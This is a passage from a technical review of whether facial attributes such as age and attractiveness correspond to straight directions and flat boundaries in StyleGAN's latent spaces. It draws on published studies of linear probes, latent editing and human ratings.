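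Two features with a missing combination can both have flat boundaries in Z, but only if the boundaries are parallel. Two hyperplanes that cross divide Z into four regions, one for each combination, while two parallel hyperplanes divide it into three. For example, if there are no long-haired men, Z could have men on one side, long-haired women on the other and short-haired women in between. A single direction then controls both features, so lengthening hair always means moving away from "male". Features with a missing combination must therefore either have a boundary that bends or share a direction. Combinations that are merely rare, as long-haired men presumably are on Flickr, have a milder effect of the same kind.

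The argument shows that features can be straight in W, but not that they are. Suppose we bent W in an arbitrary but reversible way and changed the synthesis network to undo the bend before generating the image. Every z would still give the same face, so the discriminator, which receives only images, would give the same output. The pressure toward a straight W that Karras and colleagues conjectured must therefore come from what is easier for the networks to learn.

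Gaps in W also cause trouble for editing. Even if longer hair has a perfectly straight direction in W, adding it to a short-haired man's code moves the code into the gap. The generator has had no training there, so a direction that is right about the attribute can still produce a bad picture. Karras and colleagues' measure of smoothness, where lower is smoother, provides some evidence that such regions exist. In the finished StyleGAN's W, it averaged 234.0 over the whole line between two codes but 195.9 at the ends, which are codes the mapping network produces. In the Z of a traditional generator, which has no gaps, the two figures were almost equal, at 412.0 and 415.3.

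### Several values, cycles and combinations of parts

Some attributes, such as hair colour, are hard to describe with a single direction whatever the training photographs contain. CelebA has separate yes-or-no labels for black, brown, blond and grey hair. If hair runs from dark to light along one direction, a hyperplane can separate black at one end or blond at the other, but brown lies between them, so no single hyperplane can separate it from both. Black, blond and grey might instead sit at the corners of a triangle. A straight line could then separate each colour from the other two, but the direction from black to blond would differ from the direction from grey to blond.

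In *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues used rendered images in which every feature takes more than two values. For simplicity, they trained each edit to turn a feature's first value into its last. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the intermediate values appear in order during the edit.

Hue is harder still, because it runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Suppose a generator stored hue as an angle θ in a plane, with w = (cos θ, sin θ). Adding (1, 0) moves a hue at 90 degrees back to 45 and one at 270 degrees forward to 315, and it sends the hue at 180 degrees to (0, 0), where the angle is undefined. Turning every hue forward by the same amount requires moving along (−sin θ, cos θ), a direction that changes with θ. A flat boundary can still separate any one colour from the rest.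 For example, the line w₁ = 0.9 separates the reds from the other hues.

The direction a car faces is also cyclic. *LARGE* (Nitzan, Gal and colleagues, 2021) estimated it from distances to a hyperplane, but kept only photographs with angles between −90 and 90 degrees. A straight scale can fit this half circle because it has two ends. Portraits don't need this restriction because few people are photographed from behind.

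Khrulkov and colleagues illustrate another problem with a toy figure in which the codes with and without an attribute interlace. No single vector moves all the codes that lack the attribute into the group that has it. The four eyeglasses codes from the discussion of separability, where only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have glasses, behave this way. Adding (0, 2) or (−2, 0) puts glasses on (1, −1), but (−1, 1) needs (2, 0) or (0, −2), so no single vector works for both. Khrulkov and colleagues' experiments suggest that something similar happens in generators of images other than faces.

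The last group of troublesome attributes depends on combinations of features, as apparent age may. Suppose an attribute requires both w₁ > 0 and w₂ > 0, and its score is the smaller of the two values. The boundary is a right-angled corner, so it isn't flat. Adding (1, 1) still raises the score by exactly 1 from every code, but it needlessly changes both features when the face lacks only one. If the attribute is instead present when w₁ and w₂ have the same sign, no direction raises the score from every code.

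The table gives the accuracy of the best hyperplane for these shapes when codes follow a standard normal distribution. The extremes are the highest and lowest 2 per cent of scores, as in InterFaceGAN.

| Attribute is present when | Score | Accuracy on all codes (%) | Accuracy on extremes (%) | Does one direction raise every score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ lies between −0.674 and 0.674 | 0.674 minus the size of w₁ | 75 | 75 | No |
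| w₁ and w₂ are both positive | the smaller of w₁ and w₂ | 87.5 | almost 100 | Yes |
| w₁ and w₂ have the same sign | w₁ × w₂ | 62.5 | 75 | No |

High accuracy on the extremes therefore makes the two most damaging shapes unlikely. It can't show whether an attribute depends on a single straight feature or requires two features together, but a fixed direction works tolerably in both cases.

### Does the score rise evenly?

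Nitzan and colleagues tested the even scale more directly than the others discussed so far. They distinguished it from the existence of a direction and called these the "two linearities" of the latent space. For generated faces, they plotted the head's left-right angle against the code's distance from a pose hyperplane. A straight line accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the angle (R² = 0.92).

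They then used such distances to estimate head pose and age in photographs. An encoder found the W+ code of each photograph, and they computed its distance from the hyperplane layer by layer and added these up, giving more weight to the layers that affect the attribute most. A line of the form

estimate = a × distance + b

converted the distance to degrees or years, with a and b fitted to a few labelled photographs. With 20 labelled photographs, their estimates of age were off by 7.46 years on average. A network designed for age estimation, CORAL, had an average error of 7.59 years after training on 20,000.

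Nitzan and colleagues checked for unevenness by replacing the line with polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 5. If age rose quickly at first and then levelled off, a polynomial should have fitted better. The line did better with few labels, and the polynomials did equally well with a thousand. This is good evidence that pose and age rise evenly with distance on average, at least within the range that photographs cover.

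This result is weaker evidence about edits. The line and the polynomials used only each face's distance, so they could not detect an influence from any other direction, which would look like scatter around the line. For example, suppose the score is f(w) = w₁(1 + k w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are independent standard normal variables. Among all faces with a given w₁, the average score is exactly w₁, so the scale is perfectly even on average, but adding 1 to w₁ raises a particular face's score by 1 + k w₂. If k is 0.3, R² is 0.92, the same as for pose, and about one face in twenty responds to the edit less than half as strongly as the average face. If k is 1, R² is 0.5, and the edit lowers the score for 16 per cent of faces. This variation could be larger for age, where the average error is seven years, than for pose.

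For pose, some evidence also comes from the edits themselves. Nitzan and colleagues moved random codes up to 9 units in either direction along the pose vector, beyond which the images deteriorated. They labelled each of the 45,000 resulting faces with the angle their line predicted for the size of the move, then trained ordinary image networks on these labels. The best network estimated the pose of real photographs with an average error of 3.23 degrees, compared with 2.97 for the distance method. The labels must have been about right on average, though a network trained on so many faces can tolerate considerable error in individual labels.

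Another of their results shows that a flat boundary and an even scale are different properties. They fitted hyperplanes for "old" and "young" in several feature spaces. In the features of a network they had trained to classify the photographs, the hyperplane classified 88 per cent of validation photographs correctly, compared with 82 per cent in StyleGAN's latent space. Yet distances from StyleGAN's hyperplane gave better estimates of age. A likely reason is that training a network to sort faces into two groups pushes the groups apart but does little to keep a 50-year-old at the right distance from a 60-year-old.

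Most attributes have no natural unit like degrees or years. Whether the score for "smiling" rises evenly depends on how the classifier expresses it. A probability can't keep rising by the same amount, because it stops at 1, but the same classifier's raw output, before conversion to a probability, might rise evenly. If a score always increases, relabelling its scale can make it increase evenly. For attributes without units, the meaningful question is therefore whether the order is right. Nitzan and colleagues tested this by sorting photographs by latent distance and asking people which of three orderings they preferred. For hair colour, hair length, makeup and expression, an average of 71 per cent chose the ordering by latent distance, and 22 per cent chose an ordering by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The margin was narrowest for expression, at 53 to 43 per cent.

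Every attribute that Nitzan and colleagues tested looked linear to them, but they doubted that all attributes are linear. They also chose attributes for which editing methods had already found a usable direction, which made those attributes more likely to look linear.

### Do the directions turn?

The same-vector claim would be doubtful if the directions that matter in W changed across the space. In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) looked for such changes in StyleGAN2's mapping network. When z changes slightly, w moves a long way in some directions and hardly at all in others. At each code, they computed the directions of greatest movement from the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its rates of change. They measured the angles between the sets of directions at different codes.

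The sets of main directions at two random codes differed far more than those at two neighbouring codes, whose z vectors were 0.1 apart. The sets at random codes still differed less than two randomly chosen sets of directions would. So the main directions turn across W but stay partly aligned. Choi and colleagues concluded that W is warped as a whole and that this explains the limited success of fixed directions.

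Choi and colleagues measured only the mapping network, however, and an attribute also depends on the synthesis network. Suppose the mapping network places all codes on a quarter-circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the age score is w₂. The direction of greatest movement turns 90 degrees from one end of the arc to the other. Age still satisfies all three claims, because adding (0, 1) always raises the score by 1. But while this vector initially follows the arc at (1, 0), at (0, 1) it leaves the arc at a right angle and takes the code into a region where the generator never trained. Turning directions are therefore a more reliable sign that an edit will spoil the image than that it will fail to change the attribute. Choi and colleagues did find that long moves along fixed directions spoiled images sooner than moves along local ones.

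Codes also seem to occupy a thin region of W. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, found that the 150th strongest direction of movement in W is about 0.005 times as strong as the first. The codes around any given code therefore spread out mainly in far fewer than 512 directions, and a vector chosen for the whole of W will usually point partly out of the region.

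The follow-up also compared the eight layers of the mapping network using a ratio called Distortion. For each layer, this is the typical angle between the main directions at two random codes, divided by the typical angle at two close codes. A low value means that directions turn little across the space. The seventh and eighth layers, the eighth being W itself, had the lowest values in all the StyleGAN models. Choi and colleagues also measured how much worse images become along a fixed direction than along a local one. Across the layers, this loss of quality correlated with Distortion at 0.98 in a model of cats, and at 0.81 and 0.70 in two models of faces. Each correlation comes from a handful of layers in a single network, so the exact values mean little.

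The link between Distortion and attributes is less consistent. In tests with 40 CelebA classifiers, layers with lower Distortion were clearly better at separating the attributes in StyleGAN and in a smaller version of StyleGAN2, but the relationship was only moderate in the standard StyleGAN2. A layer in that model whose directions barely turn may therefore still separate attributes poorly.

*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports "surprisingly little curvature" in variational autoencoders, which learn by compressing and reconstructing images. Straight lines in their latent spaces were close to the shortest paths through the images. This doesn't contradict the results for StyleGAN2, because the experiments covered only variational autoencoders, trained on celebrity faces and house numbers, and measured distances between images.

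### Linear in which space?

The layer-by-layer comparison shows that one and the same generator can look more or less linear depending on where one reads the code. The choice is wider than the layers a network happens to have. Take the attribute with the parabolic boundary, f(w) = w₁ − w₂², and describe each code by two new numbers:

u₁ = w₁ − w₂²  and  u₂ = w₂

The equation w₁ = u₁ + u₂² recovers the old code, so the generator still makes the same pictures. But the score is now u₁, the boundary is the straight line u₁ = 0, and all three claims hold. Shukor and colleagues raised the average accuracy of hyperplanes using a flow made of steps much like this one.

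A path that is straight in one space can be curved in the other. Changing only u₂ leaves the score unchanged and follows a straight line in the new space. In the old space, the same edit follows a parabola, because w₁ must change with w₂ to keep the score constant.

A continuous, reversible remapping of a single number can stretch and squeeze the number line but not reorder it, so it cannot remove the bump. With a second number, it can come very close to doing so. The codes with the attribute form an endless vertical strip, with codes that lack it on both sides. Almost no codes lie above w₂ = 5, so we can cut the strip off there. The strip then has a single U-shaped edge, which a remapping can pull out into a straight line. A hyperplane in the new space correctly classifies all but a tiny fraction of codes. With enough bending, there is nearly always some space in which an attribute looks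 linear.

A remapping that keeps straight lines straight can still change the probe direction, because it may not preserve right angles. Suppose the probe direction is n = (0.6, 0.8), and we double the first number of every code. The score 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ becomes 0.3w₁' + 0.8w₂', where w₁' and w₂' are the new numbers, so the boundary is still flat. The direction at right angles to it is now proportional to (0.3, 0.8), which is (0.15, 0.8) in the old coordinates, about 26 degrees away from n. The same thing can happen between W and S, because StyleGAN's styles are affine functions of w. A probe in W and a probe in S may therefore classify every face the same way and still produce different edits.

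Lengths also depend on the coordinates, and equal steps in the code may not look equal in the picture. In *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021), an earlier version of their study, Shukor, Yao and colleagues took photographs three at a time and asked which of two was closer to the third. Distances in W+ agreed with a network's measure of visible difference 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. After a remapping trained partly for this purpose, agreement rose to 83 per cent. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) proposes measuring distance between the images and using that measure to define distance between the codes. The length of an edit then no longer depends on the coordinates used for the code, though it does depend on how the images are compared.

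So "age is linear" has a definite meaning only for a named space, and a straight direction is more informative in some spaces than in others. The generator learned W without age labels, so a straight direction for age in W is a discovery about what the generator learned. Shukor and colleagues built W* by training a remapping with attribute labels, including "Young", so a straight direction for age there is largely what they trained the remapping to produce.

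## Two hard cases: age and attractiveness

Researchers often succeed in editing age and attractiveness with a single fixed vector for each, even though Young and Attractive seem to be among the CelebA labels least likely to have a flat boundary, out of 40. The Young label reduces a number of years to yes or no, and the signs of age in a face appear at different times of life. Attractiveness has no unit and depends on who is looking. When an edit fails, the cause may be the shape of the latent space or the labels.

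### What a yes-or-no label does to age

An annotator who thinks youth ends at 30 and one who thinks it ends at 45 will disagree about everyone in between, even if both guess every age correctly. This probably explains some of the 169 disagreements over Young when two annotators relabelled 1,000 CelebA images. If each annotator made independent mistakes at the same rate e, they would disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so 16.9 per cent disagreement gives an e of about 9 per cent. Even a perfect probe would then match one annotator's labels only about 91 per cent of the time.

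Splitting a continuous attribute at a threshold doesn't make the boundary curved, though. If age in years varies linearly in W, then "under 30" and "under 45" have flat, parallel boundaries. One could test this by fitting separate linear probes for "under 18", "under 40" and "under 65" and measuring the angles between their weight vectors. If the visible signs of age change over a lifetime, the vectors should point in different directions.

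The signs of age do change over a lifetime, from the shape of the head and face in childhood to wrinkles and grey hair decades later. Suppose that heads grow until age 20 and wrinkles form only after that, and that a generator stores head growth in w₁ and wrinkles in w₂, both measured in years. A person of age t then has the code (t, 0) up to age 20 and (20, t − 20) afterwards. The sum w₁ + w₂ always equals the person's age, so a linear probe can predict age perfectly.

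Its direction, however, is (1, 1). Editing a 10-year-old into a 50-year-old along this direction adds (20, 20) and gives (30, 20), which has the intended sum of 50. But a real 50-year-old has the code (20, 30), so the edited face has ten years too much head growth and ten years too little wrinkling. The edit also passes through (15, 5), a teenager with wrinkles. All three meanings of "linear" hold in this example, yet the edit produces a person who couldn't exist. A realistic path from 10 to 50 has to change direction at 20, when head growth stops and wrinkling starts.

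So a linear probe may predict age well even where a straight edit models ageing poorly. Nitzan and colleagues' accurate age estimates from latent distance are evidence only about prediction, so they don't answer the strongest objections to a straight direction, which concern editing.

### No single channel for "young"

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu and colleagues looked for single style channels in StyleGAN2 that control one attribute without changing the others. They started with CelebA's 40 attributes and dropped 14. Nine of these rarely appear in the generated faces, three describe a neutral or very common state (such as having no beard), and they considered two, Attractive and Heavy Makeup, highly subjective. They found at least one suitable channel for 16 of the remaining 26 attributes and none for the other ten, including Young.

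Wu and colleagues did find channels for wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses, which are all associated with age. They concluded that changing "young" requires several channels at once.

This finding makes it unlikely that a single channel controls age, but a single direction still could. Changing one channel means adding a vector in S with only one nonzero entry, but a direction can have any number of them. If three channels controlled wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, adding (2, 1, 0.5) to them would be a fixed, straight edit, and a hyperplane could classify faces by a weighted sum of all three. A probe for age in W typically has hundreds of nonzero entries.

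The search sometimes missed channels, so one may exist even where it found none. It found none for Arched Eyebrows or Bushy Eyebrows, but a different search in the same study, for channels with a localised effect, found one for each.

The generator can vary the signs of age separately, such as by adding grey hair without wrinkles. "Older" could therefore mean many different mixtures of changes, and the mixture a probe finds depends on which signs occur together in its training faces. Whether the boundary is flat depends on how the classifier or viewer combines the signs. If wrinkles and grey hair each add a fixed number of years to a face's apparent age, the boundary is flat. If either sign alone is enough to make a face look old, the boundary has a corner, like that of the attribute that requires two features at once.

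### Evidence for a straight age direction

The probe for age in a study of facial weight is a useful check because it had to classify ordinary faces as well as extreme ones. In *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN*, Pinnimty, Zhao and colleagues (2020) wanted to make faces look thinner or heavier without altering anything else, so they also needed directions for age, gender and an open mouth. They generated 10,000 StyleGAN faces and kept 9,900, which one of them labelled by hand as thin or heavy. To label these faces for the other three attributes, they trained image classifiers on about 200,000 CelebA photographs. They then fitted logistic regressions, another kind of linear classifier, on 70 per cent of the latent codes and tested them on the rest.

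| Attribute | Accuracy of the labelling classifier on CelebA (%) | Accuracy of the linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93.5 | 83.1 |
| Age | 88.6 | 80.3 |
| Facial weight | labelled by hand | 79.9 |
| Mouth open | 82.0 | 75.3 |

The probe agrees with 80.3 per cent of the classifier's labels, but some of those labels are wrong. If the classifier was as accurate on generated faces as on CelebA, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, the probe's true accuracy would be about 89 per cent, since 0.893 × 0.886 + 0.107 × 0.114 = 0.803. If the probe instead reproduced all the classifier's mistakes, its true accuracy would be 69 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two.

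Age doesn't look unusual here. Its probe was less than three points behind the one for gender, which is usually considered one of the easiest attributes to separate. Among the three attributes with classifier labels, the probes rank in the same order as the classifiers. Three attributes are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this order if much of the error came from the quality of the labels rather than from a badly curved boundary for age. The share of young faces also matters, because if four in five faces were young, always answering "young" would be about as accurate as the probe.

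A more direct test is to move faces along the direction and see whether they age. Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel did this in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025). They used UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 photographs of people aged 0 to 116, and inverted a selection of them into StyleGAN2's W. They then fitted a linear support vector regression to predict age in years, rather than a classifier to separate young from old. They edited faces in the usual way, by moving them along the regression's vector n.

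They trained on only 1,336 faces, half under 18 and half over 25, which is few for a regression with 512 coefficients. Even if the training ages were randomly shuffled, an ordinary least-squares regression would account for about 38 per cent of their variation. A good fit to the training faces would therefore mean little, so the evidence has to come from the edits.

Luevano and colleagues divided 3,494 other faces into nine age groups and moved each face's latent code in both directions along n. They then generated the new faces and estimated their apparent ages with a separate network. Negative steps made faces look younger and positive steps made them look older, but the change was uneven, especially for faces that started out very young or very old. They therefore fitted a polynomial to each age group to calculate the step needed to change apparent age by a given number of years.

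This is good evidence that one vector can change age in both directions, and evidence that equal steps along it don't change age by exactly equal amounts. It doesn't show that the direction must change. An age estimator can't output an age below zero and may be unreliable for the very old, so its output would level off at both ends even if the faces kept changing steadily. The range of faces the generator can produce may also be limited, since a three-year-old's face can't be made much younger.

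How far Luevano and colleagues could change a face's apparent age depended on the starting age. They required 75 per cent of the edited faces to still match the original person according to a face recognition network. Within that limit, they could make children much older and old people much younger, but could do little in the opposite directions. The range also depended on the recognition network. With EdgeFace, they could edit children's faces to apparent ages from 2 to about 30, while with IResNet50 the range was narrower.

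They also tried to improve the edit by changing only some of the 512 numbers. They used statistical analyses to find which numbers vary with identity and which with age, then set some entries of the edit vector to zero and, in some versions, shrank others. All of these versions gave a larger change in age for the same rate of recognition. The masked vector is still the same for every face, so it is a fixed direction like the original. The regression's vector was evidently not the best straight direction, so a poor edit along a probe direction doesn't show that every straight edit would work poorly.

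### The case against it: a whole lifetime

*Only a Matter of Style* (Alaluf, Patashnik and Cohen-Or, 2021) makes the best-known argument against a straight age direction. It argues that realistic faces occupy a curved region of StyleGAN's latent space, so the path that controls age need not be straight, and a straight path may leave the region. The paper focuses on ageing from about 5 to 85 and beyond, where face shape, skin and hair must all change.

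In their system, SAM (Style-based Age Manipulation), one encoder finds the photograph's W+ code. A second encoder takes the photograph and a target age and outputs a correction to that code, so no path has to be specified in advance. An unmodified StyleGAN2 generates a face from the sum. During training, Alaluf and colleagues picked a random target age between 5 and 100 for each photograph. They penalised the second encoder if an age-estimation network's estimate differed from the target, if the face changed too much, or if a recognition network no longer matched the face to the same person. They relaxed this last penalty for larger age changes. A second pass then had to return the face to its original age.

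To see what the encoder had learned, they fed it the same photograph with many target ages and plotted the resulting codes in two dimensions. The paths were curved, and their shape differed between stages of life. Paths for different people were similar but not identical. For comparison, they trained an InterFaceGAN direction on the same StyleGAN2 model. It worked poorly for large age changes, and moving faces along it also changed hair colour and added glasses, which older people in the training photographs are more likely to wear.

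The curve in the plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Nothing in SAM's training favours a straight path, so some curvature was almost certain. Its importance depends on how far the path strays from the nearest straight line relative to the path's length, which is hard to judge from a two-dimensional plot. Even though the curved path works, a straight one might also have worked.

SAM and InterFaceGAN also differ in more than the shape of the path. SAM learned from estimates of age in years, while InterFaceGAN learned from young and old labels. SAM's training penalised unwanted changes to the face, but a probe is trained without checking how its direction changes the image. SAM could also adjust each of the 18 layers differently, and vary those adjustments from one photograph to the next. To isolate the effect of curvature, one would train a single fixed vector in W+ with all of SAM's penalties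 and compare it with SAM. That vector might well do much better than the probe direction.

Luevano and colleagues compared their straight edit with SAM and reported better results for the straight edit across large age gaps, partly because its faces were more similar to the original, as measured by a recognition network. This isn't enough to show that the straight edit is better, because real faces also change with age. Alaluf and colleagues had used a recognition network to compare 50 pairs of photographs, each showing one person at two ages. The pairs scored an average similarity of only 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match, and the score fell as the age gap grew. An edited face that matches the original very closely after 50 years may therefore not have aged enough. For this reason, they also asked people to name celebrities in SAM's pictures. People were right for 90 per cent of the pictures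 at a target age of 5 and 87 per cent at 65. Two rival ageing methods did about equally well at 65.

People also disagree about what an age edit should change. Alaluf and colleagues considered it a success that SAM preserves hair colour, but they also noted that most people's hair turns grey or recedes, and suggested adding such changes afterwards with other edits. Ageing a 30-year-old's face to 80 while keeping the hair brown changes fewer attributes but is less realistic. A straight direction that adds grey hair along with wrinkles may accurately reflect how old people look in photographs.

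### When "young" rises in both directions

A linear scale could not describe age along a direction if faces looked younger whichever way one moved along it. Serna (2025), in *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, reported something close to this in the latent space of a face recognition network rather than a GAN. Such a network turns each photograph into a point on a high-dimensional sphere, placing photographs of the same person close together and those of different people further apart.

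Serna looked for groups of people whom these networks tend to confuse. The method starts with a few similar faces and averages their codes, giving each person equal weight, to get a direction. It then adds the face most closely aligned with that direction, recomputes the average, and repeats until no remaining face is aligned closely enough. One of the resulting groups consisted mainly of young, white, blonde women. To check what this group's direction meant, Serna moved codes along it, turned them back into pictures with the generator Arc2Face, and ran an attribute classifier on the pictures.

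Moving towards the group raised the probability of Blond Hair, Female and Young, as expected. Moving away from it also raised the probability of Young. Serna suggested nonlinear structure, an underfitted representation or entangled attributes as possible explanations. A revised version in 2026 added a second generator, InfiniteYou, whose images did not strictly reproduce the rise in Young in both directions, so the first generator, Arc2Face, may have contributed to this result.

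This result has other limitations. The direction came from a whole group of people and was not a probe for age. Serna also used different faces for the two halves of the test, adding the group's traits to 1,000 random CelebA faces but removing them from members of the group, so a single face might not show both rises. The result is a good reason to check both directions of an age edit in a GAN, but it provides hardly any evidence about what that check would find.

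Nobody has shown that the boundary for age is strongly curved in W. Some curvature is likely, since nonlinear probes generally do better than linear ones, but imperfect labels and an imperfectly chosen vector could explain the failures so far. It is much more likely that a straight edit can't model aging over a whole life, because children and adults age in visibly different ways. An edit from age 30 to 50 avoids most of that problem.

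### Why a linear fit to attractiveness might be poor

Wu and colleagues removed the Attractive attribute before searching for channels, so their study doesn't show whether it is linear. The labels are subjective, but a probe may still predict them quite well. A probe could fit poorly because raters disagree, because the score is highest for an intermediate face rather than an extreme one, or because the label partly stands in for gender, youth or make-up. These causes call for different remedies.

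The two annotators who relabelled CelebA disagreed about Attractive on 377 of 1,000 images. If we assume, as for Young, that their mistakes were independent, each would be wrong on 25 per cent of the images, and a perfect probe would match one annotator's labels only 75 per cent of the time. A probe that scored 72 per cent against such labels would be nearly as good as possible, although it would look much worse than an age probe that scored 85 per cent.

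Some of these disagreements come from carelessness or bad days, but others come from differences in taste, and calling those mistakes assumes that there is a right answer. The review *Face evaluation* argues that complex judgments of faces depend on the face, the participant, and how particular participants respond to particular faces, so researchers need models of individual people. *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived* takes this approach with Western and East Asian participants, using a separate linear regression for each participant to predict attractiveness from the shape and complexion of computer-generated faces. The preferences differed between cultures.

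Differences in taste don't make the boundary nonlinear if researchers average the ratings. If each rater's score is a linear function of the code, with a different vector for each rater, then the average score is also linear, and its vector is the average of theirs. A majority vote, however, can produce a nonlinear boundary. Suppose three raters call a face attractive when w₁, w₂ or w₃ respectively is positive. Each rater's boundary is flat, but the boundary of the majority vote has corners. If the three features are independent and normally distributed, the hyperplane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0 matches the majority on only 84 per cent of faces. Combining yes-or-no labels by majority vote can therefore make attractiveness look less linear than it is for any single rater.

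Averaging ratings also removes much of the noise. If only 20 per cent of the variation in single ratings reflects differences between faces that raters agree on, the share for the average of 30 ratings is 30 × 0.2 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or 88 per cent.

### Linear models of averaged ratings

*Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) is the most useful study on attractiveness because it includes ratings of this kind for StyleGAN2 faces. The researchers generated about 10,000 faces, removed those with visible faults, and kept 1,004. More than 4,000 online participants each rated faces on one of 34 attributes, including age and attractiveness, using a continuous slider. Every face received at least 30 ratings for each attribute, more than a million in all.

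For each attribute, Peterson and colleagues then fitted a linear regression from a face's 512 numbers to its average rating. They used W because it gave better results than Z in all their analyses. With so few faces for 512 dimensions, the regression needed a penalty on large coefficients, and they measured the fit only on faces left out of the regression.

The regression explained between just over 50 and almost 80 per cent of the variation in average ratings (R²) for most attributes, including age and attractiveness. The exceptions were whether a face looked typical, familiar or gay. The best possible prediction was estimated by repeatedly splitting the raters in half at random and measuring how well one half's averages predicted the other's. Raters disagreed less about age and masculinity than about the other attributes. For attractiveness, as for most of the others, the fit improved considerably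 as the number of ratings per face rose from 5 to 30, which suggests that disagreement among raters caused a good part of the error.

These figures aren't on the same scale as the accuracies that probe studies report, which makes them look worse by comparison. If ratings and predictions both follow a normal distribution, an R² of 0.5 corresponds to classifying 75 per cent of faces correctly as above or below the median, and an R² of 0.8 to 85 per cent. Shen and colleagues' probe for age in the older PGGAN classified 75.3 per cent of the in-between faces correctly. By this rough conversion, a linear model describes attractiveness in StyleGAN2 at least about as well as that probe described age.

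At 1,000 faces, adding more still improved the fit for almost every attribute, so the linear model had not reached its limit. Any remaining gap between the fit and the raters' agreement could come from too little data as well as from curvature.

Editing faces along these directions also changed how people rated them. In 20 further experiments with about 1,000 new participants, Peterson and colleagues took 50 generated faces and 50 real ones and set each to the average level of an attribute and to half a standard deviation above and below it. Ratings rose with the level for all ten attributes tested, except for familiarity in real faces. A fixed vector in W can therefore make most faces look more attractive to the average participant, at least over a modest range. The participants were mostly white Americans, so the vector describes their average taste.

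### Is the most attractive face an average one?

A score that peaks at an intermediate face is the worst case for a linear probe, as the example of an attribute that lies in the middle showed. Attractiveness may be such a score, because psychologists have long found that people like average faces. *Locating attractiveness in the face space (2008)* reports that white, Asian and African faces were more attractive the closer they were to their group's average face. If closeness to the average were all that mattered, shortening a face would make it more attractive if it were unusually long but less attractive if it were already unusually short.

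Said and Todorov (2011), in *A Statistical Model of Facial Attractiveness*, compared two simple predictors of attractiveness, closeness to the average face and sexual dimorphism (how masculine or feminine a face looks), with a regression on a face's position in a space of many dimensions. According to Bloomberg's *What Makes a Face Appealing to the Opposite Sex?*, the model used ratings of thousands of faces by 20 male and 20 female students, who judged faces of the opposite sex. Averageness and dimorphism explained relatively little of the variation in ratings, particularly for men's faces, and position explained much more. So attractiveness doesn't simply peak at the average face, though it may still peak somewhere else.

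Whether it does depends on the quadratic terms. In a linear regression, the score can only rise or fall steadily along each dimension. Adding the square of each dimension, with a negative coefficient, lets the score rise to a peak and then fall. Take the score f(x) = x − c x², where x is a face's position along one direction and follows a standard normal distribution. A straight line explains 1 / (1 + 2c²) of the variance in this score, which is its R². The table shows where the peak lies for two values of R², one at each end of the range that Peterson and colleagues found.

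| R² of the straight line | c | Position of the peak | Share of faces past the peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 standard deviations above average | 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.41 standard deviations above average | 8 |

An R² of 0.5 is thus compatible with an edit that makes nearly a quarter of faces less attractive from the first step. This is a worst case, in which the squared term accounts for all the variance the linear fit leaves unexplained and none of it is noise. The editing experiments might have missed such a peak, because average ratings can rise while the ratings of some faces fall, and because the edits covered a range of only one standard deviation.

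Researchers could answer the question with fairly little work by using the existing ratings. The squares and pairwise products of 512 numbers come to 131,328 terms, far too many to fit to 1,004 faces. But Peterson and colleagues also compressed the codes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and found that as few as ten dimensions may account for most of the predictable variation. Ten dimensions have only 55 squares and products. If adding these 55 terms improved predictions on held-out faces more for attractiveness than for age, that would be good evidence of a peak or some other curvature.

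Peterson and colleagues described a different kind of nonlinearity. The faces they studied included children, and they pointed out that "attractive" may mean something different for a child than for an adult. They suggested that an attribute might consist of several related directions, each valid in its own part of the latent space. The best vector would then depend on the starting face, and a single probe would find a compromise among those directions.

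### When "attractive" stands in for something else

If labellers mostly called young women with make-up attractive, a probe for Attractive would learn to detect youth, femininity and make-up. The probe could still be accurate, perhaps unusually so, because the label would correlate with gender, which is among the attributes that probes predict best. But using the probe's direction to make a man's face more attractive would make him look like a woman. High accuracy for Attractive therefore wouldn't prove that the generator has a direction for attractiveness itself.

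The boundary bends only if the label depends on a combination of attributes. If labellers required a face to be both young and female, the boundary would have a right-angled corner, which a hyperplane can still fit fairly well. A hyperplane would fit far worse if the same feature made women more attractive and men less so, because no direction would then make both more attractive.

*A new data-driven mathematical model dissociates attractiveness from sexual dimorphism* provides some evidence on both points, using computer-generated East Asian faces. More masculine faces were rated less attractive whether they were male or female, so femininity, at least, affected attractiveness in the same direction for both sexes. The study then subtracted from the attractiveness vector its component along the masculinity vector. Moving faces along the remaining vector changed their attractiveness ratings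 but not their perceived masculinity. Attractiveness therefore overlaps with femininity but also includes something else that a linear direction can capture. The study used a model of face shape and colour rather than a GAN, so the separation may not be as clean in W.

Age probably complicates attractiveness edits more than gender does, because a vector that makes faces more attractive by making them look younger may have no useful effect on a face that is already young.

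### Comparing all 40 labels in other generators

In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes for all 40 CelebA attributes, including Young and Attractive. They fitted them to the codes of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a related model called a VQVAE, a normalising flow and a diffusion model, each of which made images of 64 × 64 pixels. They fitted none to their GAN, which has no encoder to turn CelebA's labelled photographs into codes, so the probes can't be used to compare Young and Attractive directly in a GAN.

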